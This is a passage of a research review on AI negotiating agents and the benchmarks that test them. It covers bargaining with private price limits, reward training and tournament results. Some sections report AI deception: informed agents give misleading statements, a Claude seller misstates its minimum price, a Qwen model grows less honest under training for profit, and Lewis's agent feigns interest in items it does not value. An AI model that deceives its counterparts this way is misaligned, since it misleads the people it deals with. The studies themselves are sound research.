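Knowing the other side's price limit didn't help either. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had pairs of AI agents haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Both agents sent a message and named a price in each round, for up to six rounds. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Some agents knew both limits, while others knew only their own and a range containing the other's.

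Economic theory predicts that the better-informed side should take most of the surplus, but the opposite happened with all five models. Uninformed buyers took 58% to 70% of it from sellers who knew both limits, and uninformed sellers took 62% to 68% from buyers who knew both.

The main reason seems to be that uninformed agents made bold first offers. In about two thirds of negotiations, their first offer was beyond the other side's true limit, compared with 5% to 7% when both agents knew everything. Informed agents made milder first offers and conceded more. Bold openings were fairly safe in this experiment, because the two limits always allowed a deal and at least 97.5% of negotiations succeeded. Where many pairs of negotiators have no zone of agreement, the same openings might end more talks.

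The informed agents tried to mislead. GPT-5.2, given both limits and the whole conversation, rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against their own interest). When one side knew both limits, the informed agents averaged 1.0 to 1.3, close to "misleading but technically true". The uninformed agents were slightly trusting, scoring 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale for trust. In one negotiation, a seller built on Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum price about a dollar above its real one.

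The exact scores depend on the judge. A second judge, the model GLM 5.2, classed more statements as outright lies, but the two judges ranked the experiments in almost the same order. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had one member of their team check only 20 negotiations.

They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible. They didn't reward it for deception, but it became less honest anyway. Its honesty score fell by 0.35 when it trained as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller, while prices moved in its favour by 35% to 47% of the surplus. The trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared in a version without messages, so that advantage had depended on what the buyer wrote. The trained seller relied more on aggressive offers.

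Training of this kind can make talk useless as evidence. In the earlier example, suppose buyers with a limit of 110 learn to say "90 is my limit" every time instead of 60% of the time. The claim then leaves the chance of 110 at 50%, so no forecaster can learn anything from it. A seller who still assumes the old rate of bluffing would put the chance too low, at 37.5%. Offers would still carry information, because a buyer who wants a deal eventually has to bid.

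### Inferring and assigning a social value orientation

Social value orientation (SVO), the weight a person gives to someone else's payoff, may be harder to infer from language than a bargaining limit, because selfish negotiators have good reasons to sound generous. In the camping corpus, 56% of the labeled players are prosocial. If half of the prosocial players and 40% of the proself ones said they wanted a deal that is fair to both sides, hearing this from a player would raise the chance that the player is prosocial only from 56% to about 61%.

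The noise in these labels makes the task even harder. Singh's forecaster, ST-GFN, takes the label as an input, so its results don't show whether a program could infer SVO from the dialogue. A direct test would be to train a program to predict the label from some players' messages, then compare its accuracy on other players with the 56% baseline.

A person's SVO does help predict cooperation in simpler games. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, studied the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. The pot grows with each pass, and whoever stops the game gets 75% of it. In their earlier experiment, people with a higher SVO cooperated more.

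The evidence is less clear for bargaining, since SVO on its own had no significant link to how the campers felt about their deal or partner. The effect of a person's character may also depend on what they are negotiating. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites earlier research in which being agreeable and outgoing was a disadvantage when people split a fixed amount, but not when they could create value by trading. Agreeableness isn't the same as SVO, but an SVO label might likewise predict payoffs in one kind of negotiation and not another.

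Researchers can also give a language model an SVO through its prompt. Saponara and colleagues put real players' slider-test answers in the prompts of eight models and told the models to act accordingly. A higher SVO generally made the models less likely to stop the game. Adding the answers brought the models' choices closer to those of the human players, cutting the average error by 25% in one version of the game and 36% in another. But in the version where both players get nothing if nobody stops, choosing at random was still closer to human behaviour than six of the eight models were.

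The models didn't have a stable social value orientation (SVO) of their own. When they took the slider test without an assigned SVO, their scores changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. GPT-5.4 looked self-interested when it chose for itself and prosocial when it predicted what a participant would choose. The scores also didn't explain how the models played the game by default.

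In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told agents to be greedy, fair or selfless and had them split $10 in each of 2,700 games. One agent proposed a split and the other could accept or reject it, for up to five rounds. Greedy proposers chose a strategy labelled greedy in 896 of 899 opening proposals, but ended up with 60% to 64% of the money on average, when the researchers had expected at least 70%.

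That expectation was for opening proposals, so ordinary concessions may explain part of the gap. But even in their opening proposals, the greedy agents missed their target by more than the fair agents did. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative makes them negotiate more mildly than instructed, but they didn't compare these models with versions without that training.

Vaccaro and Curhan propose setting the warmth and dominance of AI negotiators on a numerical scale to study human bargaining. They caution that an agent's displayed warmth need not reflect a stable disposition like a person's, and that raising a setting from 60 to 70 may not have the same effect as raising it from 70 to 80. The same caution applies to using such agents to produce training data for a forecaster. An agent acts out the social value orientation (SVO) in its prompt, while a person may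 hide theirs, so a forecaster trained on these dialogues could overestimate how much people's words reveal about their SVO.

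## How do learned agents turn talk and private limits into offers?

On each turn, an agent that bargains in ordinary language decides which terms to propose, accept or refuse, and which words to use. Lewis and colleagues, who collected the DealOrNoDeal corpus of dialogues between people dividing books, hats and balls, trained one neural network to make both decisions at once. Most later designs separate the two decisions.

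### One network for terms and words

The network of Lewis and colleagues takes in the player's goals as six numbers and produces its side of the dialogue word by word. They first trained it to imitate people, using each human conversation twice, once from each player's side. It had to predict both players' words, so it can also simulate a partner. When the dialogue ends, another part of the network reads all of it and outputs a split of the objects.

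An agent trained by imitation conceded easily, averaging 4.7 points out of 10 against people, who averaged 5.8. One reason is that there are few ways to say "deal" and many ways to phrase a counter-offer, so accepting is often the single most likely reply.

To make the network bargain harder, Lewis and colleagues had it practise against a frozen copy of itself. After each conversation, training adjusts how likely the network is to use each of its words again, by an amount proportional to

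0.95^(words remaining) × (points scored − average points so far)

Lewis and colleagues trained their agent by having it negotiate with a frozen copy of itself. They kept the copy frozen because the language drifted away from human English when both networks changed. If the average score was 5, a conversation that earned 8 points made the agent more likely to use the same words again, and one that earned nothing made it less likely to. Training adjusted the last words of a conversation the most. After every four rounds of this practice, the agent spent a round imitating human dialogues.

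Rollouts let the network plan its replies without further training. It drafts 10 possible replies and simulates the rest of the conversation five times after each one, playing both sides. It multiplies each simulated score by the probability it assigns to the resulting split given the dialogue, since players who enter different splits get nothing. Then it sends the reply with the highest average.

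Suppose the agent values the book at 4, each of the two hats at 3 and the balls at 0, and its partner has just offered it both hats. The agent could accept or ask for the book too. The simulated scores below are invented, and all use a confidence of 0.9.

| Reply | Five simulated scores | Average | Average × 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deal" | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 5.40 |
| "I need the book too" | 10, 10, 10, 6, 0 | 7.2 | 6.48 |

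The agent asks for the book, but the calculation depends on how readily the simulated partner gives in. If real people's responses produced scores of 10, 6, 6, 0 and 0, asking for the book would be worth only 3.96, and the agent should have accepted instead.

The results suggest this happened often. The table compares each agent's scores against the frozen imitation model and against people, counting failed talks as zero.

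| Agent | Score against the model | Score against people | People's score | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With practice | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Although the agent with both methods outscored its human partners, it earned no more than the imitation agent. It scored 8.0 points when it reached a deal, but it failed to reach one in over 40% of negotiations. Many people preferred zero points to giving in to a partner who repeated the same demand every turn.

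In one dialogue, an agent that valued only the hats first asked for the hats and four books. It then gave up the books and got both hats, for the full 10 points. Lewis and colleagues describe such cases as learned deception. They could also come from a simpler habit of asking for a lot at first, because the method favours any message after which simulated partners concede more.

### Separating the plan from the wording

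Training a single network on its negotiation score changes its grammar as well as its strategy. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2018) separates the two by planning a message before wording it. For each set of objects, the system learns 50 codes, each for a group of messages with a similar effect on the rest of the conversation. "I want the hat" and "You can have all the books and the balls" might share a code, though they have few words in common. One part of the system picks a code, and another turns it into a sentence without seeing what the objects are worth to the agent.

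The agent then practices against a copy of itself, and this practice adjusts only the part that picks codes. In a test of 1,000 dialogues, an agent trained this way repeated itself word for word in 1% of them, compared with 12% when practice changed the whole network. Rollouts also improved, because 10 different codes give 10 different proposals, while 10 sampled sentences may all be rewordings of one proposal. Against people, the new system with rollouts scored 7.45, while the older design with rollouts scored 6.99. Yarats and Lewis don't report how many of these talks failed, so it isn't clear whether the agent also lost fewer deals.

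In the CraigslistBargain study, He and colleagues built agents that plan in short codes a person can read. Rules turn each incoming message into a code, so "How about 150?" becomes *propose(150)*. A learned manager picks the next move, such as *counter(245)*. A generator then finds a sentence that a person used in a similar situation and fills in the price. In one version, the manager picks only the type of move, and a rule sets the price halfway between the two sides' current proposals. That version also rejects any offer worse than the agent's limit.

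People chatted with each agent and rated from 1 to 5 how human it seemed. The utility column uses He and colleagues' scale, on which a side gets 1 at its own target price and 0 at the midpoint. It seems to cover only completed sales. The last column also includes failed negotiations, scored at −1 as in He and colleagues' training.

| Agent | Seemed human | Sales agreed | Utility per sale | Utility with failures at −1 |
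|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Word by word, imitation | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| Planned moves, imitation | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Planned moves, price set by rule | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 | −0.08 |
| Word by word, trained for utility | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| Planned moves, trained for utility | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 | −0.56 |

Separating the plan from the wording kept the language sensible when agents were trained for utility. The word-by-word agent used just three sentences for 81.6% of its messages, while the one with planned moves still made sense. The separation didn't protect the agreement rate, though, because both agents learned to name their price and refuse to move. Against people, the agent with planned moves scored lowest of all on utility, and splitting the difference, which required no training for utility, scored highest.

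### Why selfish practice loses deals

He and colleagues blamed the practice partner, which tends to give in after a few rounds of insistence, whereas people would get annoyed. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, tested this explanation on DealOrNoDeal. Most of the human dialogues end in agreement, so a model that imitates them agrees to almost anything. In one practice conversation, it accepted two books that were worth nothing to it and left the other agent with 8 points. An agent that practises against such a partner never learns that greed can lose it the deal.

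They changed the training in two ways. One was to reward fairness, using a formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, which with their settings comes to

reward = own points − 0.75 × (gap between the two players' points)

Under one change, a split of 8 and 0 earned the agent a reward of 2, and a split of 6 and 6 earned it 6. The other change kept the selfish reward but replaced the agreeable partner with an agent that had already learned to be selfish. If a conversation reached 20 messages, both negotiators got zero. About 100 people then negotiated with each version.

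| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

Practising against a selfish partner halved the selfish agent's failures and made the agent better at finding splits that suited both sides. In one dialogue, the person valued only the book and the agent mostly valued the ball, and the agent proposed a split that gave the person 10 points and itself 7.

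Chawla and colleagues call this the best of the six agents. It had the highest joint score (12.09 points), but the agents' own scores didn't differ significantly, and the fair agents lost fewer deals. There is better evidence that a selfish agent needs to practise against a partner who can refuse. Practising against many kinds of partner is the obvious next step, but training became unstable when they tried it.

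### Binding offers kept apart from messages

In free conversation, it's often unclear whether "$225" is an offer, a guess or a remark about the market. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), the study that drew new private limits for Craigslist and Amazon listings, removes this ambiguity. Its language models bargain through tool calls, which are structured commands that the software carries out.

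Each agent has commands to make a binding offer, accept or reject the pending one, send a free-form message, and end the talks with no deal. It can also look up the item's past prices. The seller opens with a listing price, and the two sides then take turns for up to 10 rounds, with at most three commands per turn. Each agent also writes reasoning that the other side can't see.

The software can now calculate three measures without anyone interpreting the conversation. The *violation rate* is how often an agent accepts a price beyond its own limit. The *deal rate* is how often negotiations end in agreement. *Surplus share* is the fraction of the surplus each side gets. For the bicycle sold at 87, the buyer gets 65% and the seller gets 35%.

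Keeping offers separate from talk makes limit violations easy to count, but it doesn't prevent them. The software carries out a losing deal if an agent accepts one, so the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt to check utility before accepting.

### What won the tournament

Bergemann and colleagues ran five leading models of 2025 against each other and against themselves, in both roles. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, for 15,000 negotiations in total. Of these listings, 400 had a zone of possible agreement and 200 did not. The table covers the 400, averaged over all opponents.

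| Model | Share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Share as seller | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 49.6% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

o3 took the most and also closed the most deals, unlike the hard-bargaining agents studied by Lewis and by He. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its minimum on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, the fastest rate of any seller.

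A seller with a minimum of 80 who followed those averages exactly would ask for 243, then 153, 113 and 95. A seller who followed Gemini 2.5 Pro's averages (2.06 times the minimum, then 43% per round) would ask for 165, 128, 108 and 96. Both sellers' fourth offers are within the limit of a buyer who would pay up to 100, so the higher opening doesn't lose that sale. But a buyer who would pay up to 160, and takes the first price within that limit, pays the first seller 153 and the second 128. Economists call this price discrimination, since each buyer pays closer to their own maximum.

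The tactic works best against buyers that concede quickly. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67% of its remaining margin per round and kept only 11.6% of the surplus against o3. An o3 buyer kept 32.3% against an o3 seller. Flash also had the lowest deal rate of any buyer in the tournament, so conceding quickly didn't help it close deals.

The opening price may not have caused o3's success. The tournament included only five models, and o3 may differ from the others in many ways. The prompt also advised every model to open aggressively and concede in stages, so the tournament partly measures how well each one followed that advice. No people took part, and some might walk away when a seller asks for three times its minimum, as people did from the stubborn agents in the earlier studies.

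When there was no zone of agreement, all five models nearly always avoided a deal. The main exception was when o3 was the buyer, where GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. In contrast, o3 almost never broke its own limit.

### Training smaller models to bargain

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3 with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. In the first stage, the models imitated negotiations that the language model DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. In the second, they practised against GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed, and training rewarded them with

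*R* = 0.5 × (valid commands) + 0.5 × (commands that ran) + 0.5 × (consistency) + (surplus share)

Each part runs from 0 to 1, so the maximum is 2.5. Consistency means not accepting an offer worse than one the agent has already rejected, and not proposing terms worse than those the opponent has turned down. The model tries each scenario eight times, and training favours attempts that score above the average for that scenario.

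An agent that uses its commands properly and wins 40% of the surplus gets a reward of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. If it walks away, it gets 1.5. If it accepts a losing deal, the surplus part is zero, so it also gets 1.5. When no good deal exists, the right decision and the worst one therefore get the same reward.

The table gives results against GPT-4.1 where a zone existed. The first figure in each cell is the model's share of the surplus over all negotiations, counting failures as zero. The deal rate and the share per completed deal are in brackets.

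| Model and role | Untrained | After imitation | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 16% (70%, 22%) | 35% (86%, 41%) | 14% (70%, 20%) |
| 8B seller | 26% (80%, 33%) | 43% (70%, 61%) | 25% (78%, 32%) |
| 14B buyer | 23% (97%, 23%) | 32% (72%, 45%) | 21% (96%, 22%) |
| 14B seller | 38% (97%, 39%) | 29% (49%, 58%) | 40% (99%, 40%) |

Imitation made the models hold out for much better terms, which usually meant they closed fewer deals. It helped most where the untrained models were weakest. Against o3-mini, a model they hadn't trained with, the 8B buyer's share of the surplus on the cheapest fifth of items rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. Practice then undid almost all of this change in both models.

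Bergemann and colleagues explain this by the reward, which gives credit for closing a deal and never for walking away. That fits the 14B seller, which went from losing half its deals to closing nearly all of them and earned more overall. It doesn't fit the other three rows. In those rows, practice lowered the first figure in each cell, which is also the average surplus part of the reward. The 8B buyer's figure fell by more than half, and it also closed fewer deals. The points for well-formed commands may have outweighed the surplus, or the training may not have worked as intended. It's also odd that practice ended so close to the untrained model, since it began from the imitation-trained model and included a penalty for moving far from it.

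The gap in the reward seems to matter where no good deal exists. As a seller against o3-mini, the 8B model accepted losing deals in 4.0% of these cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after practice. The 14B model hardly ever did so at any stage. Bergemann and colleagues suggest an explicit penalty for such deals but haven't tested one.

In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) score surplus, bargaining power and how much an agent acquires, to match human preferences more closely. They report that this feedback improves language models' bargaining through both prompts and further training.

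### Letting a program choose the number

A language model can also leave the arithmetic to other software. Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, built an agent for the camping game that asks about the partner's priorities early on and then passes its estimate to a solver, a program that finds the best division of the packages under a given formula:

maximise (own points) + (1 − λ) × (partner's points), with own points no higher than a cap

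On each turn, the language model sets λ and the cap. It raised λ to about 0.9 when the partner's last offer had become greedier and lowered it to about 0.3 when the offer had become more generous.

In the CaSiNo example, P1 values water at 5, food at 4 and firewood at 3, while the partner values them at 3, 5 and 4. With λ at 0.9 and a cap of 27, P1 has to give up 9 of the 36 points. The solver gives away all the firewood, which is worth 12 to the partner. P1 would also lose 9 points by giving up one package of water and one of food, but those are worth only 8 to the partner. Language models often miss this kind of trade. The concession comes mostly from the cap, since without it the solver would keep all nine packages for P1 even at λ = 0.3.

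The solver runs many times with slightly different settings because the estimate of the partner's priorities may be wrong. A second language model, playing the partner, rates how acceptable each candidate offer is. The agent then picks an offer based on these ratings and its chosen tactic.

Kwon and colleagues ran 100 negotiations with and without this machinery against an agent built on the language model GPT-4o.

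| | With solver | Without solver |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's points per deal | 24.31 | 20.75 |
| Walked away | 16% | 4% |
| Agent's points, counting walk-aways | 21.22 | 20.12 |
| Both sides' points, counting walk-aways | 34.20 | 36.48 |

The agent gained 3.6 points per deal but only 1.1 points once walk-aways are counted, and the pair did worse overall. A fixed rule, not the solver, causes this by making the agent leave if its partner makes no concession for three turns. Against a partner told to be greedy, it left 85% of the time and averaged 7.9 points. Leaving is worth 5 points in this game, so the agent lost points whenever it walked away from a stubborn partner's offer worth 6 or more. Kwon and colleagues defend walking away partly because it protects reputation and future bargaining power, but these agents never met again. Six experts rated the agent's messages as more strategic than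 its partner's (2.91 against 1.98 out of 4), but no person bargained with it.

The language model has an even smaller role in TERMS-Bench, a price-haggling test by Zhang and colleagues. A simulator chooses each of the opponent's moves and prices, and a language model then writes the message, with instructions to repeat the price exactly and add no new information. The opponent's strategy therefore stays the same regardless of how the language model words the messages.

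In *EpiAgent* (2026), a language model instead produces a move and a message together. Its planning prompt lists the agent's target price and limit, the offers so far, and the agent's current belief about the opponent.

| Design | What chooses the terms | What writes the words | What guards against a losing deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | One network | The same network | Training only |
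| He and colleagues, with rules | Learned choice of move, price set by rule | Retrieved human sentences | A rule that rejects bad prices |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Language model, by tool call | The same model | Instructions in the prompt |
| *EpiAgent* | Language model | The same model | The limit, stated in the prompt |
| Kwon and colleagues | Solver, with a language model choosing among its offers | Language model | A rule that accepts only offers at least as good as its own last one |

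A fixed rule will hold a limit no matter how persuasive the other side is, and people can read and change the rule. A solver also finds trades that a language model may miss even when told to look for them. In the car sale Cosentino and colleagues studied, making agents write down what they would give and ask for didn't produce better deals.

A program that bargains by formula can only bargain over the terms in that formula. In the CraigslistBargain television sale, the seller dropped the price to $245 and offered free delivery if the buyer lived nearby. The parser built by He and colleagues records that message as *counter(245)*, so a rule that splits the difference would ignore the delivery. The tool for binding offers in Bergemann and colleagues' environment has a field for such extras, but their measure of surplus counts only the price. A single language model can bargain over price and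 delivery together, as the buyer did when asking for $225 with delivery, though nothing in its design ensures that it does the arithmetic correctly.

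## What do current benchmarks show about language-model negotiators?

The share of negotiations that end in agreement is a poor measure of bargaining skill, because a negotiator can close every deal by accepting whatever the other side offers. This share also now varies little among leading models. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, every buyer closed at least 86% of possible deals. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on TERMS-Bench, their price-haggling benchmark, and 12 closed at least 95%.

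A simple rule closed deals about as often as the best language models. On each turn, it gives up 30% of the distance left between its last price and its limit. It closed 99.9% of the possible deals but won only 38.7% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and won 69.4%.

One alternative is to count wins. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes NegotiationArena, an early benchmark in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 played each other at trading resources, splitting $100 and haggling over an object. The model that ended with more won. In the resource game between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, GPT-4 won 76% of decisive games when it moved second, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when it did. But Claude 2.1 gained more from moving second (2.45 units on average, against 1.38 for GPT-4), because GPT-4 often won by small margins or gave away too much.

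The partner's mistakes also affected the scores. In 20% of its haggling games, GPT-3.5 mistook the seller's production cost of 40 for its target price, so a buyer's paying 40 in those games was not evidence of good bargaining. Models also raised their payoffs by 20% against GPT-4 by pretending to be desperate, which may reflect GPT-4's weakness more than their skill.

### A partner with a known mind

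Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the simulated opponent described earlier. It follows rules they wrote, and GPT-5.2 only phrases its messages. Every agent faces the same opponents, so differences in the results come from the agents.

Each partner has a price limit, a level of urgency between 0 and 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance, all hidden from the agent. If an offer falls within the partner's limit, the partner is more likely to accept it when the partner's gain is larger, its urgency is higher or the deadline is closer. A conciliatory partner is also more likely to accept if the agent has recently held firm. An aggressive partner is less likely to accept if the agent has recently held firm or conceded quickly, so the best approach is to concede steadily in small steps.

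Each model played 1,800 episodes, 1,200 with a zone of possible agreement and 600 without. The surplus column counts failed negotiations as zero. A serious violation is an invalid move, a price outside the allowed range, or an offer or acceptance beyond the agent's own limit. Belief error is explained below.

| Agent | Surplus won | Possible deals closed | Belief error | Episodes with a serious violation |
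|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 0.222 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 0.218 | 1.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 98.2% | 0.229 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0% | 99.8% | 0.260 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% | 0.271 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.8% | 97.5% | 0.228 | 0.61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 0.228 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.4% | 98.2% | 0.237 | 2.06% |
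| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 0.212 | 1.50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.7% | 97.1% | 0.236 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 99.4% | 0.242 | 0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 0.247 | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 0.251 | 0% |
| Rule: concede 30% a turn | 38.7% | 99.9% | | 0% |
| Rule: concede 1% a turn | 27.3% | 92.2% | | 0% |

The surplus figures are accurate to within about 1.5 points, so the top two models are effectively tied. Doubao closed the most deals but won the second-lowest surplus. GPT-4o-mini won the lowest and did worse than a rule-based negotiator that hardly concedes.

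### When the partner walks away

A partner can walk away only from the fifth of the ten rounds onwards, and only if the agent's current offer falls outside the partner's limit. The chance is

σ(−4.5 + 30 × shortfall + 1.5 × lateness)

where σ is the sigmoid function, as in ST-GFN's gate. The shortfall is how far the offer misses the partner's limit, as a fraction of the range of allowed prices. Lateness rises from 0 in round five to 1 in round ten.

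Suppose prices can run from 0 to 200 and a seller will take no less than 80. A buyer who offers 60 falls short by 20, or 0.1 of the price range. The seller then has an 18% chance of walking away in round five and a 43% chance in round nine. If the buyer offers 76, those chances are only 2% and 6%.

Under this rule, a stubborn agent won't drive its partner away as long as it stays within the partner's limit, although it may run out of time. People often walk away from stubborn partners, as they did from the agents trained by Lewis and colleagues, so some of the deals that earn models surplus in TERMS-Bench might fail against people.

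The simulated partner never goes beyond its own limit, so any deal in an episode with no zone of agreement means the agent broke its limit. Across all 13 models, this happened once in 7,800 episodes, when Qwen3.6-Plus broke its limit. Two sellers in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament broke their limits far more often against o3. The newer models may be better at holding a limit, or the simulator may be less persuasive than o3.

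When no good deal exists, an episode counts as a success if the agent leaves, the partner leaves or time runs out, so a success doesn't show that the agent recognised there was no good deal. GLM-5.1 never made a false agreement, but Zhang and colleagues found that it sometimes offered prices beyond its own limit in these episodes and avoided a loss only because the partner didn't accept.

### Information that doesn't become surplus

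The simulator also lets Zhang and colleagues test whether models benefit from what the partner writes. They created pairs of partners that bargain by identical rules, but one writes in a tone that reflects its stance and the other writes neutral, noncommittal messages. Tone never changes a price or a decision, so an agent that ignored it would do equally well against both.

All 13 models did worse against the partners that sent informative messages. The loss ranged from 0.9 points of surplus for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and it was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their bargaining erratic.

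In each round, the models also estimated the partner's limit, urgency and stance, and belief error is the average error across these three estimates. Lower belief error did not correspond to higher surplus. Grok 4.20 had the lowest error but ranked ninth on surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest error and ranked fifth. For every leading model, belief error stayed flat or rose over the rounds, even as the agent saw more offers.

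Zhang and colleagues then gave some models either the exact probabilities of the partner's type, calculated with Bayes' rule, or the type itself. They compared the results with those of a reference player that computes the best move from the simulator's rules. For Claude Opus 4.7, the exact probabilities closed only 1% of the gap to the reference player, while revealing the type closed more than 100% of it.

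Almost all of the gap between Opus 4.7 and the reference player seems to come from how the model used good estimates, not from the estimates, because the reference player also works from probabilities. Zhang and colleagues, however, describe the model as limited by uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either kind of help, and 98% of its much larger gap remained after it was told the partner's type.

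The ranking changed little when Zhang and colleagues replaced the invented prices with price histories for 831 Amazon products, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across 11 models. In a run of 192 purchases that added resale values and costs, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best fixed rule, and GPT-4o-mini lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed. Each negotiation is over a single price, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can find trades across several issues.

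### Business-school cases and student opponents

In PieArena, Zhu and colleagues use richer cases adapted from MBA negotiation courses. In two of them, a recruiter and a candidate settle salary, bonus, start date, location and benefits. In another, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm that is less optimistic about regulatory approval. If the inventor thinks approval is 70% likely and the firm thinks it is 20% likely, each $100 of bonus payable on approval has an expected value of $70 to the inventor and an expected cost of $20 to the firm. Both can therefore gain by moving money from the upfront payment into the bonus. Two other cases involve only haggling over a price.

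A sixth case has no possible deal. A buyer insists on full freedom to use a site, and the seller will sell only if its current use continues. Their price limits overlap, so a careless negotiator might try to settle the matter with money. Zhu and colleagues used this case to screen 326 models and kept only those that walked away every time. Further checks left 13, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several versions of Grok. These 13 rarely accepted a deal worse than their alternative (the lowest compliance rate was 95%, for ERNIE 4.5), but the screening had already removed the models most likely to do so.

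To compare models with people, Zhu and colleagues had 23 pairs of students negotiate one of the job offers. The students achieved 87.4% of the highest possible joint surplus on average. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0%, two of Gemini 3 Pro achieved 95.3% and two of Grok 4 achieved 94.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 (80.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (75.4%) did worse than the students.

The researchers also gave the models a scaffold, extra software that keeps track of the negotiation and plans each round. With it, no model did significantly worse than the students. But these averages cover only verified agreements, and some models had fewer of those with the scaffold. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 20 verified agreements in 20 attempts without the scaffold and 12 with it. If the missing eight count as zero, its average falls from 75% to 52% instead of rising to 86%. This is a worst case, because some of the eight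 may have been agreements that the software couldn't verify. Claude Opus 4.5 improved with the scaffold under both calculations.

GPT-5 also bargained with students over a small property and took 60.3% of the surplus in a balanced set of 68 sessions. In a job negotiation with GPT-5, 40 students who had been coached on multi-issue bargaining took 53.8%, which is not significantly different from half.

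In the property case, GPT-5 was always the buyer and the student always the seller. For PieArena's other price case, Zhu and colleagues' estimates imply that two equally skilled models would split the surplus about 62 to 38 because of their roles alone. If buyers have a similar advantage in the property case, GPT-5's 60% may have little to do with skill.

### Ranking by share of the surplus

Zhu and colleagues corrected for roles when they ranked models against each other. A chess-style rating such as Elo depends on the order of the games, and a simple count of wins treats a 51% share like a 90% one. Their model predicts the share itself:

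expected share of A = σ(skill of A − skill of B + speaking-order effect + role effect)

It estimates every skill at once from all the negotiations, so the order of the negotiations doesn't matter. On negotiations not used for fitting, its squared error was 0.033, compared with 0.045 for Elo.

Without the scaffold, GPT-5 ranked first overall with a skill of 0.222, and ERNIE 4.5 ranked last with −0.357. In neutral conditions, the formula gives GPT-5 an expected 64% of the surplus against ERNIE and 52% against second-placed Grok 4.1 Fast. Rankings varied widely between kinds of negotiation, with Claude Opus 4.5 first in the multi-issue cases and eleventh at haggling over a price. The overall ranking seems to leave out failed negotiations, since they have no surplus to divide. Zhu and colleagues report deal rates separately, and these ranged from 78.9% to 96.5%.

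### Lying and reputation

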